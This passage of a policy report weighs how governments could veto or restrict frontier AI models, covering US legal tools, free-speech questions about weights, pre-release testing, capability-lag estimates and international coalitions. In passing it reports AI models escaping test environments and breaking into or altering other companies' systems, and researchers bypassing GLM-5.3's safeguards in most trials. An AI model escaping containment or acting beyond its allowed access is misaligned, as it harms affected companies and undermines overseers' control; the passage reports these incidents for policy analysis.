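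**Supply-chain rules** are the strongest existing option for a host government. The Commerce Department used them against Kaspersky's antivirus software, and the executive order behind them covers installing and using foreign technology as well as buying it. An order under these rules could apply to Amazon, Airbnb and Hugging Face even if none of them paid Moonshot anything. According to The Decoder, the department drafted rules on Chinese open models in summer 2025, but presidential advisers who wanted lighter regulation blocked them. A company challenging such an order could invoke the exemption for informational materials, since the rules rest on the emergency law that contains it.

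**The International Trade Commission** can exclude products from the United States if they infringe patents or copyrights or use stolen trade secrets. Just Security recommends this route for complaints about distillation, because Anthropic would have to prove its accusation. But in 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the commission's power covers only physical articles and not files sent over the internet. The commission could perhaps stop a shipment of drives containing Kimi K3, but people can download the model instead. Congress would probably have to change the law before the commission could exclude a download.

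**Procurement bans** have advanced furthest. The China FIREWALL Act, a House bill of October 2026, would stop federal agencies from using Chinese models or software built on them. Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill would do the same for the Defense Department and names ten developers, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Zhou points out that the section also covers "derivative models", meaning those substantially derived from a restricted model by further training, compression, merging or distillation.

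The derivative rule bars a contractor from renaming a Chinese model and selling it to the Pentagon, but it may be hard to apply to a model that has been modified several times. Cursor has acknowledged that it built Composer 2 on Kimi, but an inspector may struggle to prove where a less forthcoming company got its model. Because keeping two sets of software is expensive, some contractors may avoid Chinese models in all their work, which would extend the ban's effect to commercial products.

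**Official warnings** would not be binding, but they could still change what large companies do. The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office considered issuing one in 2025. Two House committee chairmen have since applied similar pressure by writing to Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor about their use of Chinese models.

**Liability for hosts** would have gone further. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), American companies could have hosted Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted responsibility for any resulting breaches. Few hosts could honestly guarantee the security of any large AI model, so the rule might have worked as a ban.

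Press reports in November said that officials at the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed requiring companies such as Airbnb to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. Reuters' sources described this as a way to discourage use without new restrictions that would anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea had much support or would become a formal rule. Customers might well react to such a notice, but criminals running private copies would not comply with the requirement.

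### Would a licence for weights violate free speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech, and American courts are especially suspicious of laws that require permission before someone speaks. If publishing weights is speech, a release veto over open-weight models would be such a law.

The leading precedent concerns encryption. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper about it. The State Department refused permission under its export rules. Lawfare recounts that a district court ruled that both the paper and the source code were speech and that the licensing requirement was unconstitutional. An appeals court agreed in 1999 but withdrew its opinion to rehear the case. The government then relaxed the rules, so the courts never settled whether such a licensing requirement was constitutional.

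Weights are harder to classify as protected expression than source code is. Programmers write source code in a language that other programmers can read, whereas a training process produces weights, and nobody can read an argument or an idea in them directly. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) examines whether weights qualify at all. A court could decide that they are mainly a working part of a machine.

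Bartholdi (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a model's answers contain ideas, which Americans have a right to receive regardless of their source. He also compares a developer's choice of training data and safeguards to the editorial choices of a newspaper or social-media company.

The right to receive information matters most for a foreign model, because American users can claim constitutional protection even though Moonshot, as a foreign company acting abroad, can't claim much. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. A ban on Kimi K3 meant to protect Americans from Chinese political views would face a similar objection.

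Safety rules have a better chance in court, because the government can say it is regulating what the model does. In 2001 an appeals court upheld an order against a magazine's website that had posted a program for breaking the copy protection on DVDs. The judges accepted that the program was speech but allowed the restriction because it was aimed at the program's function. In 2025 the Supreme Court likewise upheld the law against TikTok, chiefly because Congress was worried about Chinese access to Americans' data and not about particular opinions. Even after the DVD ruling, though, copies of the program stayed widely available online.

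*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. These protections could follow the Supreme Court's old rules for film censorship, which required a censor to decide quickly, bear the burden of proof and go to court promptly to defend a refusal. For a model, the equivalent would be a published standard, a short deadline and a fast appeal. These would reassure developers who fear political favouritism, though a short deadline would leave less time to test for unfamiliar dangers.

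### Should open models have to pass a safety test?

Just Security proposes that models pass tests covering hacking, biological weapons and escape from human control before they enter the American market. The same rule would apply to OpenAI and Moonshot. The government could withdraw a model later if new tests found a flaw. Anthropic's version would exempt less capable models built by start-ups and universities.

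The government's voluntary framework, by contrast, is for closed models and does not restrict open models already released. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted by Axios, says it was never the right tool for Chinese models. Developers take part because they want the American government's goodwill, which matters much less to Moonshot.

That explains why a voluntary review would miss Chinese developers, but not why it should leave out American ones. MacCarthy gives the example of Meta, whose closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet through a configuration mistake during a test and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no reason why that should exempt the new model from the same tests.

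The exclusion also rewards developers for making the less safe choice. A developer can avoid review by publishing its weights, the only form of release that nobody can undo. If the government has time to test only some models before release, skipping an open model is riskier than skipping a closed one.

The main objection is that testing an open model proves little, because users can remove the safeguards afterwards. MacCarthy replies that people can also remove safeguards from closed models through further training. This is true of some services, but the developer of a closed model can watch for it and cut the customer off. A better answer is for the regulator to remove the safeguards itself and measure what the model can then do. If the model is too dangerous without them, a promise to add better refusals should not be enough for approval.

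Some developers may find a way to pass this stricter test. Anthropic points to research with the company AE Studio on modular training, which might let a developer leave dangerous knowledge out of the published files. The regulator would also have to test whether a determined attempt could put that knowledge back.

The timing of test results matters as much as the test itself. The British and American results on Kimi K3 came out only four days before the weights. A regulator could ask developers to wait longer between the results and the release. American developers would have to comply if the law required it, but Moonshot would comply only if it valued its American business enough.

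If Moonshot published a model's weights before the test and then failed it, the United States could order American sites and cloud companies to drop the model. Many businesses would stop using it, and Moonshot would lose some influence and future sales. But Moonshot could not correct the copies people had already downloaded, so it would have less to offer the regulator after a refusal than a developer that hosts its own model.

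The Manhattan Institute suggests making Chinese models less attractive instead. American laboratories want an exemption from competition law to cooperate against distillation and other security threats. In exchange, they would have to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, each after an independent risk evaluation. The US government would have jurisdiction over these developers and could stop a dangerous release before the first download. Businesses that now choose Chinese models for their price might switch, but the proposal relies on American laboratories giving away models good enough to compete with the products they sell.

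## Does keeping a model off the home market protect people there?

A government that keeps a dangerous drug off the home market protects most people there, because a drug mainly harms those who take it. Antibiotics are an exception, since their overuse in one country can breed resistant bacteria that spread to others. With frontier models, harm that crosses borders may be the larger part of the problem. Keeping a model off the home market doesn't stop a criminal abroad from using it to break into the computers of a hospital there.

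### Four kinds of harm

A model could harm people in the refusing country in four ways.

- **Harm to users at home**, such as bad medical advice or a leak of personal data.
- **Misuse by people at home**, such as a resident who uses the model for fraud.
- **Misuse from abroad.** Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by an American defence consultancy, mentions that suspected Chinese attackers had reportedly turned autonomous AI on several government organisations in another Asian country by mid-August 2026.
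- **Harmful actions by the model itself.** According to Booz Allen, the model that broke into Hugging Face during an OpenAI test had found new vulnerabilities on its own and escaped from its test environment.

Suppose that releasing a model would cause 100 units of expected harm in the home country: 20 to home users, 30 from misuse at home, 40 from abroad and 10 from the model's own actions. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the true shares. If the government bans the model at home and leakage is 20 per cent, the ban averts four-fifths of the first two kinds of harm, or 40 of 50 units. It averts none of the harm from abroad, and none from the model's own actions if these start on foreign computers where the model still runs. People at home therefore still suffer 60 units of harm, whereas they would suffer none if the developer withheld the model from everyone.

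Both results are too favourable to the government, because people who want to misuse a model will try harder to get around a ban than ordinary customers will. If 80 per cent of the misuse at home continues, the ban averts only 22 units.

Withholding the model everywhere may not avert all 100 units either. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during a test, so a rule that covered only release would not have prevented it. Thieves could also steal an unreleased model. Carpenter and Ezell point out that a drug that fails in trials usually sits on a shelf with little risk of anyone taking it, whereas an unreleased model has little protection beyond cybersecurity and intellectual property law.

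### Adding a foreign substitute

The calculation also assumes that the refused model has no rival. Suppose instead that a foreign company has published the weights of a model that would do half as much harm in the same hands, and that everyone who loses access to the refused model switches to it. The table shows how much harm remains.

| Kind of harm | No veto | Domestic ban | Withheld everywhere | Domestic ban, with substitute | Withheld everywhere, with substitute |
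|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users at home | 20 | 4 | 0 | 12 | 10 |
| Misuse by people at home | 30 | 6 | 0 | 18 | 15 |
| Misuse from abroad | 40 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 20 |
| The model's own actions | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| **Total** | 100 | 60 | 0 | 80 | 50 |

The substitute halves the benefit of either measure. The domestic ban now prevents 20 units of harm instead of 40, and withholding the model everywhere prevents 50 instead of 100. If the substitute were just as harmful as the refused model, neither measure would prevent any harm.

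### The case against a national veto

Castro, in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, bases part of his case against a veto on such substitutes. He wrote the essay for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Other countries will keep producing frontier models.
2. Anyone will be able to get the open-weight ones online.
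3. American companies will bear the burden of compliance, while foreign competitors face fewer constraints.
4. Restricting the main American providers will do little to stop determined attackers, who can find similar abilities elsewhere. Castro compares this to the debates over encryption.
5. A veto would therefore weaken the American industry without much reducing access to advanced models.

Other countries keep producing strong models, but only a few developers work at the frontier, and their models are not interchangeable. In July 2026, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), the British and American government testers, compared Kimi K3 with the best American models. Each model attempted a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached between steps 28 and 29.

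The testers also asked the models to exploit 41 known vulnerabilities in part of the Chrome browser. The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run their own commands on the victim's machine. The best models achieved it for 20 of the 41 on average, and Kimi K3 never did. But an attacker may need only one success, and Kimi K3 completed the network attack once.

Some of this advantage disappeared within weeks. In August Z.ai released GLM-5.3. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic, say in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that it can build complete exploits without human help. Anthropic had announced the same ability in Claude Mythos Preview in April. Castro is therefore right that substitutes will come, but this one took almost five months.

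Castro is right that people can get the files online, but most still need a law-abiding hosting company to run a very large model. Responsible businesses would also worry about liability. A hospital that harmed a patient while using a model the regulator had refused would probably struggle to convince a court that it had been careful.

If the government in the earlier example also bans the substitute, and only a quarter of the people who lose the leading model go to the trouble of using the substitute, the domestic ban prevents 35 units instead of 20. But the people most willing to go to that trouble may be the ones the government most wants to stop.

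The type of veto determines whether domestic companies bear most of the burden. A ban on sales in the United States applies to Moonshot as well as Anthropic, although Moonshot may care less about the lost sales. An order to withhold a model worldwide, like the one Anthropic received in June 2026, binds only companies under American control and gives their foreign rivals a chance to win customers everywhere. Castro's complaint is therefore strongest against worldwide orders, which would also protect people most.

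His comparison with encryption leaves out the difference in quality between foreign and American AI models. A foreign encryption program can be as strong as an American one on the day a ban begins, because the best methods are public, but a foreign AI model that is several months behind may fail at the hardest step of an attack.

Once the substitute catches up, however, it may suit attackers better than the original. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get around GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of their simulated tests. The same techniques all failed against safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic, which makes Claude, competes with Z.ai, which makes GLM, but CAISI had found a similar weakness in the previous version, GLM-5.2, whose safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop exploits.

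Castro's argument works well against a permanent veto, but a temporary one could still be worthwhile if the substitute takes long enough to arrive and people use the time well.

### How far behind are the substitutes?

Researchers usually measure the gap in months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes an open-weight model's score on a general index and finds the first day the public could use a closed model that scored at least as well. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier.

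Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) compares models' hacking ability on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that on the short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released four months earlier. In a 32-step attack on a simulated network, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older.

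CAISI (2026) borrows a statistical method from exams, treating models as students and test tasks as questions. The chance that model *i* solves task *j* is:

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

Here θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns the difference between them into a probability of success. If ability equals difficulty, that probability is 50 per cent. CAISI converts ability into points on a scale where each extra 200 points roughly triples the odds of success. It gave the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro had an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed more than nine times in ten.

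The research group Epoch AI also combines test scores into indexes, including one for hacking. Lee and Barry (2026) used the hacking index to assess GLM-5.3 in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

| Open-weight model | Weights published | Ability measured | Months behind | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | November 2026 | General | 2 at release, 3 by December | Raschka |
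| Amazon Ergo (United States) | December 2026 | General | 6 | Raschka |
| GLM-5.3 (China) | August 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 | Lee and Barry |
| GLM-5.2 (China) | June 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 (China) | June 2026 | General | 6 | CAISI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (China) | April 2026 | General | 8 | CAISI |

Even estimates of how far the same model trails the frontier can differ widely. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about two months behind, AISI's short hacking tasks put it five months behind, and CAISI's wider set of tests put it eight months behind.

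The measured gap between models depends heavily on the choice of tests. A test that every good model passes cannot show a gap. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 96 per cent on one mathematics competition in CAISI's set, but on a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 78 per cent.

Developers can also choose which results to publish, and their models' training data may include questions from public tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and included some private ones, so its estimate is more convincing than DeepSeek's.

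The gap also varies by subject. Kimi K3 beat leading American models at website design but trailed them at hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months in understanding photographs of furniture assembly, while Epoch AI puts the average lag on its general index since January 2026 at four months.

Raschka compares open-weight models only with closed models that the public can use, and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The gap between the best open-weight model and the best model in existence could therefore be larger than this comparison shows.

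It is unclear whether the gap is closing. AISI's estimate of the lag in hacking fell from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026, but Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag rose from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. For a veto motivated by concern about hacking, 4–7 months is a reasonable working estimate, though a particular rival could appear much sooner.

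### What a few months are worth

A veto on the leading model protects people until an equivalent appears elsewhere. If the hypothetical 100 units of harm would build up evenly over a year and the equivalent arrives after five months, withholding the leading model everywhere prevents about 42 units, while a domestic ban prevents only about 17.

If defenders use the five months to fix half of the weaknesses that attackers would have exploited, they also halve the harm over the remaining seven months, averting another 29 units. A domestic ban gives them no such head start, because attackers abroad can use the model from the first day.

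A veto has little further value once a rival releases an equivalent model. If a regulator holds a model back for eight months and an equivalent appears after five, people at home go without the model for three more months while attackers use the rival. A worldwide veto might slow the rival down, since competitors cannot distil a model without access to it. But if a government keeps delaying its own country's developers, a foreign company may take the lead, and a veto on domestic models will then no longer delay attackers.

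Mythos Preview is the best example of how defenders can use a delay, although Anthropic restricted it without a government order. Anthropic's selected partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Z.ai later took a similar but much shorter precaution. It held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested the model's safeguards and gave selected security partners access, Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

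Finding a vulnerability protects nobody until the fix reaches users, and publishing the fix can help attackers in the meantime. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports an Epoch AI test of this, using security fixes that Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, had published but not yet sent to users. GLM-5.3 worked backwards from the fixes to the flaws and, for six Firefox releases, built attacks that could read files on a user's computer as soon as the user visited a malicious website. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. Software companies could therefore use the time a veto gives them to shorten the wait between publishing a fix and delivering it.

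Some defenders are also much slower than attackers. Papadatos, a critic of open release quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, says that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. A five-month delay may be long enough for a browser company but too short for a hospital with equipment that is hard to update.

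The benefits also depend on who gets early access. CEPS warns that the window will help only if it extends beyond companies such as Amazon and Apple. The journalists Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai made the same complaint about Mythos and argued that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced tools too. Z.ai had a product to promote, but the complaint is fair, since large companies depend on software that small teams maintain.

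### Did the delay prevent a disaster?

In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) doubts that keeping Mythos Preview closed made much difference. More than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He concluded that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview's weights had been released in April, though he expected more cyberattacks.

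A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures followed in October, affecting widely used software such as GitLab. On 30 October Lambert wrote that he largely stood by his view but was nervous about it, and that "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive and turbulent period. He also pointed out that an exploit is only one step in an attack. In the Firefox example, the attacker still has to get people to visit the malicious website.

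The lack of a disaster may mean that defenders fixed the worst weaknesses before GLM-5.3 arrived, which would make the delay very valuable. But the danger may also have been smaller than people feared, in which case the delay mattered less. Nobody has compared attacks on the software that Mythos Preview's users examined with attacks on similar software they didn't examine. That comparison would help distinguish between the two explanations.

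### The cost of waiting

Delay also keeps useful products from people. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an article in the technology policy newsletter Out of Control, gives the example of the heart drug propranolol. The FDA first approved it in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and did not approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. The article cites estimates that this and related delays led to thousands of deaths a year. It argues that regulators may be too cautious because the public blames them for a dangerous drug but rarely notices the people who died waiting for a good one.

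A veto on a general-purpose model would delay many products at once, including tools for reading medical scans and discovering drugs. But the newsletter is misleading when it compares the 10 to 15 years needed to develop a typical drug with the 10 to 15 months for which a model stays current. Most of those years are spent on research and trials, and a review of an AI model could be much shorter.

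People can also keep using older models while they wait, so they lose only the improvement the new one would have brought. That loss may be small for someone who uses a model to write emails, but large for a patient whose disease only the new model would have recognised.

Defenders could lose the most from a ban. If a country bans a model and other countries do not, attackers abroad can use it while the country's own security teams cannot. If this makes misuse from abroad 25 per cent more harmful in the original example, that harm rises from 40 units to 50, and the ban averts 30 units overall instead of 40. If leakage among people who misuse the model at home is also 80 per cent, the ban averts only 12 units.

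A government can avoid much of this harm by refusing general release while letting approved security teams use the model. *Out of Control* opposes approval regulation but considers early access for defenders reasonable. Castro also wants the government to test frontier models, but in partnership with their developers. He would spend more on CAISI and on repairing insecure systems, many of which attackers already exploit without advanced AI. A country that can't stop a model's release abroad would need those repairs whether or not it banned the model at home.

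## Could several countries make a veto bind together?

A country whose market is too small to influence a developer on its own may succeed if other countries make the same demand. The EU already works this way for its 27 members. A larger group could put more revenue at stake, as long as its members agree on what they want and none makes a separate deal.

### Adding markets together

Suppose two countries want a change to a hosted model, and the change would cost the developer 40. The developer can't make a separate version for them. If it ignored them, it would keep 10 per cent of its revenue in those countries. As in the earlier decision model, approval is certain once the developer complies, and there is no fine.

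| Who makes the demand | Revenue at stake | Developer's gain from complying | Developer's gain from ignoring the demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A alone | 30 | −10 | 3 |
| Country B alone | 40 | 0 | 4 |
| Both together | 70 | 30 | 7 |

The two countries can get the change only by acting together. Any joint market worth more than about 44 would be enough, because the developer would lose more than 40 by ignoring the demand.

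The two countries have to ask for the same thing. If A and B wanted different changes that each cost 40, the developer would have to spend 80 to earn 70, so it would do better to ignore them both.

The countries also have to keep enforcing the veto together. If A lets the unchanged model in after all, the developer can earn the full 30 there and another 4 from leakage in B. That makes 34, compared with 30 if it complies, so it will drop the change. A developer therefore has good reason to offer A something, such as a new data centre, in return for admitting the unchanged model.

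A larger group might also reduce leakage. A company in country A could no longer buy access through a subsidiary in country B, and VPN users would have fewer neighbouring countries to route traffic through. Nobody has measured how much difference this would make.

Countries that act together still have limited leverage, even over a company that earns a lot abroad. In 2025, all foreign countries combined were worth only half as much to Anthropic as the American market. A coalition of them could probably have obtained a concession much more expensive than a watermark, but it could not have expected Anthropic to give up a model that was selling well to Americans.

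Pooling is even less effective against a developer that gives its weights away. In the earlier open-weight example, each country adds only 0.2 to what the developer will spend on compliance, so more than 25 would have to join to get a change that costs 5. If the developer earns nothing abroad, no number of countries is enough. Coalition members could still order their own cloud companies to drop the model, but to influence the developer they would need to threaten something other than lost sales.

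### Certifying countries instead of companies

One proposal would threaten the developer's whole country with a loss of trade. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) suggest an International AI Organization that would certify countries' oversight of AI. To be certified, a country would have to write agreed minimum standards into its law and show that its regulator could enforce them. The organization might judge regulators partly by results, as the Financial Action Task Force does when assessing countries' work against money laundering.

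Governments could meet the standards in different ways. In the version that Trager and colleagues sketch, a country would require three kinds of licence:

- one for developing and deploying any model trained with more than about 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk
- one for the companies that train such models, which would have to show that their security was good and that they had followed the rules before
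- one for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips, which could not serve unlicensed developers and would have to report customers who were training frontier models.

Certified countries would refuse to import products whose supply chains included AI from an uncertified country. They could also refuse to sell that country advanced chips and other things it needs to build AI.

This could put pressure on a developer that has no foreign customers. Suppose a government loses its certificate because it let a company publish dangerous weights. The company may lose nothing, but the country's exporters of phones, cars and software that contain AI would lose sales and have good reason to demand stricter rules at home. The government could then use its control over the company, which foreign regulators lack.

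International agreements often fail because each member would rather let others punish a country that breaks the rules. Trager and colleagues would therefore make enforcing the trade restrictions a condition of certification, so a country that kept buying from an uncertified one could lose its own certificate. They admit that this stronger agreement would be harder to launch, and that if one large market left, others might leave too. They suggest that a small group of countries could start and let others join later.

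A 2022 review by Hoffman and colleagues found that treaties with a trade component were much more likely to achieve their aims. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because governments may attach trade penalties only to agreements they already want to keep.

The import ban would be hard to enforce because a customs officer cannot tell which AI model helped to write a program or design a car. The timber trade has a similar problem, since certified and uncertified planks look alike. Certifiers deal with it by auditing each company that handles the wood. Auditors could try the same with AI, but a software company can change the model behind its product in an afternoon.

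A more serious problem is that the United States would probably fail certification, because it has no mandatory testing before release. Certified countries would then have to stop importing American AI and the many products built on it, which few governments would do. China might fail too, since its mandatory tests don't cover hacking ability.

Both countries would also worry about espionage. Trager and colleagues want national regulators to do most of the inspecting, partly so that foreign officials don't get access to a laboratory's secrets. The international organisation would check the regulators' work and inspect companies directly only for countries that asked it to, such as small ones without the necessary staff.

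### What happens to airlines from countries that fail

Civil aviation is one of the models for this proposal. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, audits how well each country oversees its airlines and publishes the results, but it leaves enforcement to governments. The US Federal Aviation Administration also assesses countries itself against ICAO's standards, putting those that meet them in Category 1 and the rest in Category 2.

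Trager and colleagues write that the agency can ban a failing country's airlines from operating in the United States. Usually, though, airlines that already fly there can keep their existing flights under closer inspection but can't add new ones, and American airlines can't sell seats on those flights as their own. An airline that doesn't yet fly to the United States generally can't start unless it hires aircraft and crew from a Category 1 country.

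Several countries with large airlines have lost their Category 1 rating and regained it.

| Country | Downgraded | Restored | Time in Category 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | January 2014 | April 2015 | 14 months |
| Mexico | May 2021 | September 2023 | Over 2 years |
| Malaysia | November 2019 | October 2022 | Almost 3 years |
| Philippines | January 2008 | April 2014 | Over 6 years |
| Thailand | December 2015 | April 2025 | Over 9 years |

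The downgrades led to changes in how governments supervised their airlines. India recruited more safety inspectors, and Mexico amended its aviation law.

Thailand had less reason to hurry, because its national airline had stopped flying to the United States a few weeks before the downgrade. The Thai government dealt much faster with the serious safety concerns that ICAO had raised in 2015, and ICAO lifted its warning in 2017. Japan and South Korea, which mattered far more to Thai airlines, had responded to those concerns by restricting new flights from Thailand. This fits the idea that a government acts faster when it has more trade to lose. But Mexico took over two years even though its airlines depend heavily on American routes, so market size can't be the only factor.

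In 2019 foreign regulators also acted together against an American product. A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March, less than five months after another had crashed in Indonesia. China grounded the aircraft the next day and the EU the day after, while the American regulator still considered it safe. The United States grounded it on 13 March. Boeing then changed the flight-control software on every 737 MAX, including those flown by American airlines.

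The 2019 grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX is a good precedent for a joint veto, since dozens of host countries refused an aircraft that its home regulator had approved. But they had evidence from two similar crashes that had killed 346 people. They could also see each aircraft on radar and keep it out of their airspace, which protected people on the ground as well as passengers. A national ban on an AI model doesn't protect bystanders in this way.

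Countries also had decades to agree on aviation standards. AI regulators would start with much less agreement on what a safe model is, and the countries they most needed to audit would be the United States and China. The United States can restrict a country like Thailand with little harm to itself, but Thailand could do little to the United States in return.

### Chips and cloud computing

Even a developer with no foreign customers needs chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the advanced chips used for AI, and TSMC manufactures nearly all of them in Taiwan. TSMC depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the finest patterns on a chip. A few governments acting together could therefore deny a developer the chips it needs.

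In the earlier example, the open-weight developer would spend at most 0.2 to keep its market in one country. If losing access to new chips would cost it another 10, it would spend up to 10.2, enough to pay for a change that costs 5. But if it could make up 60 per cent of that loss with smuggled, rented or locally made chips, the loss would fall to 4. The developer would then spend at most 4.2, so it would refuse to make the change.

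The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Japan and the Netherlands added controls on chipmaking equipment in 2023. The evidence so far suggests that these controls have made computing power scarcer for Chinese developers but have not cut them off:

- **Scarcity.** DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and not a lack of money.
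- **Smuggling.** Researchers at the Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers took somewhere between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as their middle estimate. In December 2025 American prosecutors described a single network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips.
- **Renting abroad.** The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, so that they could train a model on Nvidia chips in a data centre there.
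- **Local production.** In 2023 Huawei sold a phone with an advanced chip that a Chinese manufacturer had made without ASML's best machines.

The controls have not stopped a Chinese company from releasing Kimi K3, a very large and capable model. They may partly explain why Chinese models remain several months behind at hacking, but American companies also have more money and a head start, and nobody has established how much each factor contributes.

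American policy has also changed with the state of trade relations. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. Less than a year later, the United States tightened its restrictions just before Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists the new restrictions among the things that could strain relations after the summit.

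The present chip controls are poorly suited to enforcing a veto because they depend mainly on where a company is based. Moonshot could not get better chips by testing its models more carefully or keeping its weights private, so it has nothing to gain from complying, much like a developer that has received a final refusal. For chips to work as leverage over safety, the countries that control them would have to sell more to developers that passed the tests. The United States has military and commercial reasons not to do that for Chinese developers. Trager and colleagues expect that even a certified country might not qualify for chips, because governments consider more than safety when they restrict exports.

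Cloud computing is easier to take away than a chip, since the owner of a data centre can cut off a customer at any time. The owner is also well placed to notice a large training run, and the American rules of November 2026 on remote access to chips could help governments identify the customer. It is too early to know how well the rules work. Even if they work well, a Chinese developer can still use data centres in China.

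If only one country enforces such rules, a developer can rent computing power in another. Governments that control exports of missile technology and chemical-weapons ingredients have dealt with a similar problem by agreeing on a "no undercut" policy, under which members avoid selling what another member has refused to sell. A coalition could apply the same policy to AI chips and cloud services, but only a handful of governments control the supply. Even if Britain, India and Brazil combined their markets, they would still need the United States, Taiwan or the Netherlands to withhold the hardware.

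### Would rules become weaker or stricter?

Countries in a coalition also compete for AI companies and data centres. A government may relax its rules to attract them, and its neighbours may feel they have to follow. Even the fear of this can delay regulation. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain wants an international agreement before it introduces its own AI law, although members of Parliament are pressing for stronger oversight at home.

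Rules have become stricter in other industries. European drug regulation, for example, moved towards the American standard. Trager and colleagues also point to privacy law. After the EU adopted its General Data Protection Regulation in 2016, companies such as Apple and Microsoft changed their policies to keep access to the European market, and the law influenced regulation in at least 120 countries.

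There are signs of similar copying in AI. Carpenter and Ezell note that the United States, Japan and Canada set up AI safety institutes after Britain did. But an institute that only tests models is easy to copy, because it doesn't drive any company away. Governments outside the EU have been much slower to give their institutes the power to refuse a model.

Stricter drug and privacy rules spread after a very large market adopted them. For AI, the largest market and most of the leading developers are American, and the US government opposes global rules. The EU could still lead on changes that are cheap enough for developers to make everywhere, as it did with Claude's watermark. When a change is more expensive, the first country to require it has more reason to fear that developers will stay away.

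Carpenter and Ezell argue for common minimum rules because harm from AI can easily spread between countries. They also think governments would need to cooperate in watching for new models.

They worry, however, that regulators would learn less from each other if these minimum rules turned into uniform ones. This would matter more for AI than for medicines because the science of testing AI is so young. If every regulator relied on one test, developers could train their models to pass it, and no regulator would catch a danger that the test missed.

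A coalition could try to get both benefits by agreeing on a core set of tests and letting each member add its own. The core would keep costs down for developers and make it harder for them to play one country off against another. The extra tests would show whether the core was missing something. But each extra test would raise the cost of compliance, and a government could use one to protect its own companies. Trager and colleagues note that the International Electrotechnical Commission prevents this in electrical equipment by forbidding countries to repeat tests that another member has already carried out.

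### International talks in late 2026

No government has proposed a joint veto. The main multilateral plan is Britain's "Manchester Compact", which Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes to agree during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four principles. Humans should be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong, developers should disclose risks and incidents, independent experts should check how developers manage those risks, and AI should serve the public and be kept from people who would misuse it.

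The announcement sets no conditions on market access. It also specifies no consequences for a developer that refuses an independent check, or for a country that allows the refusal. Britain's AI Security Institute plans to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December, and Burnham has offered its expertise to other countries.

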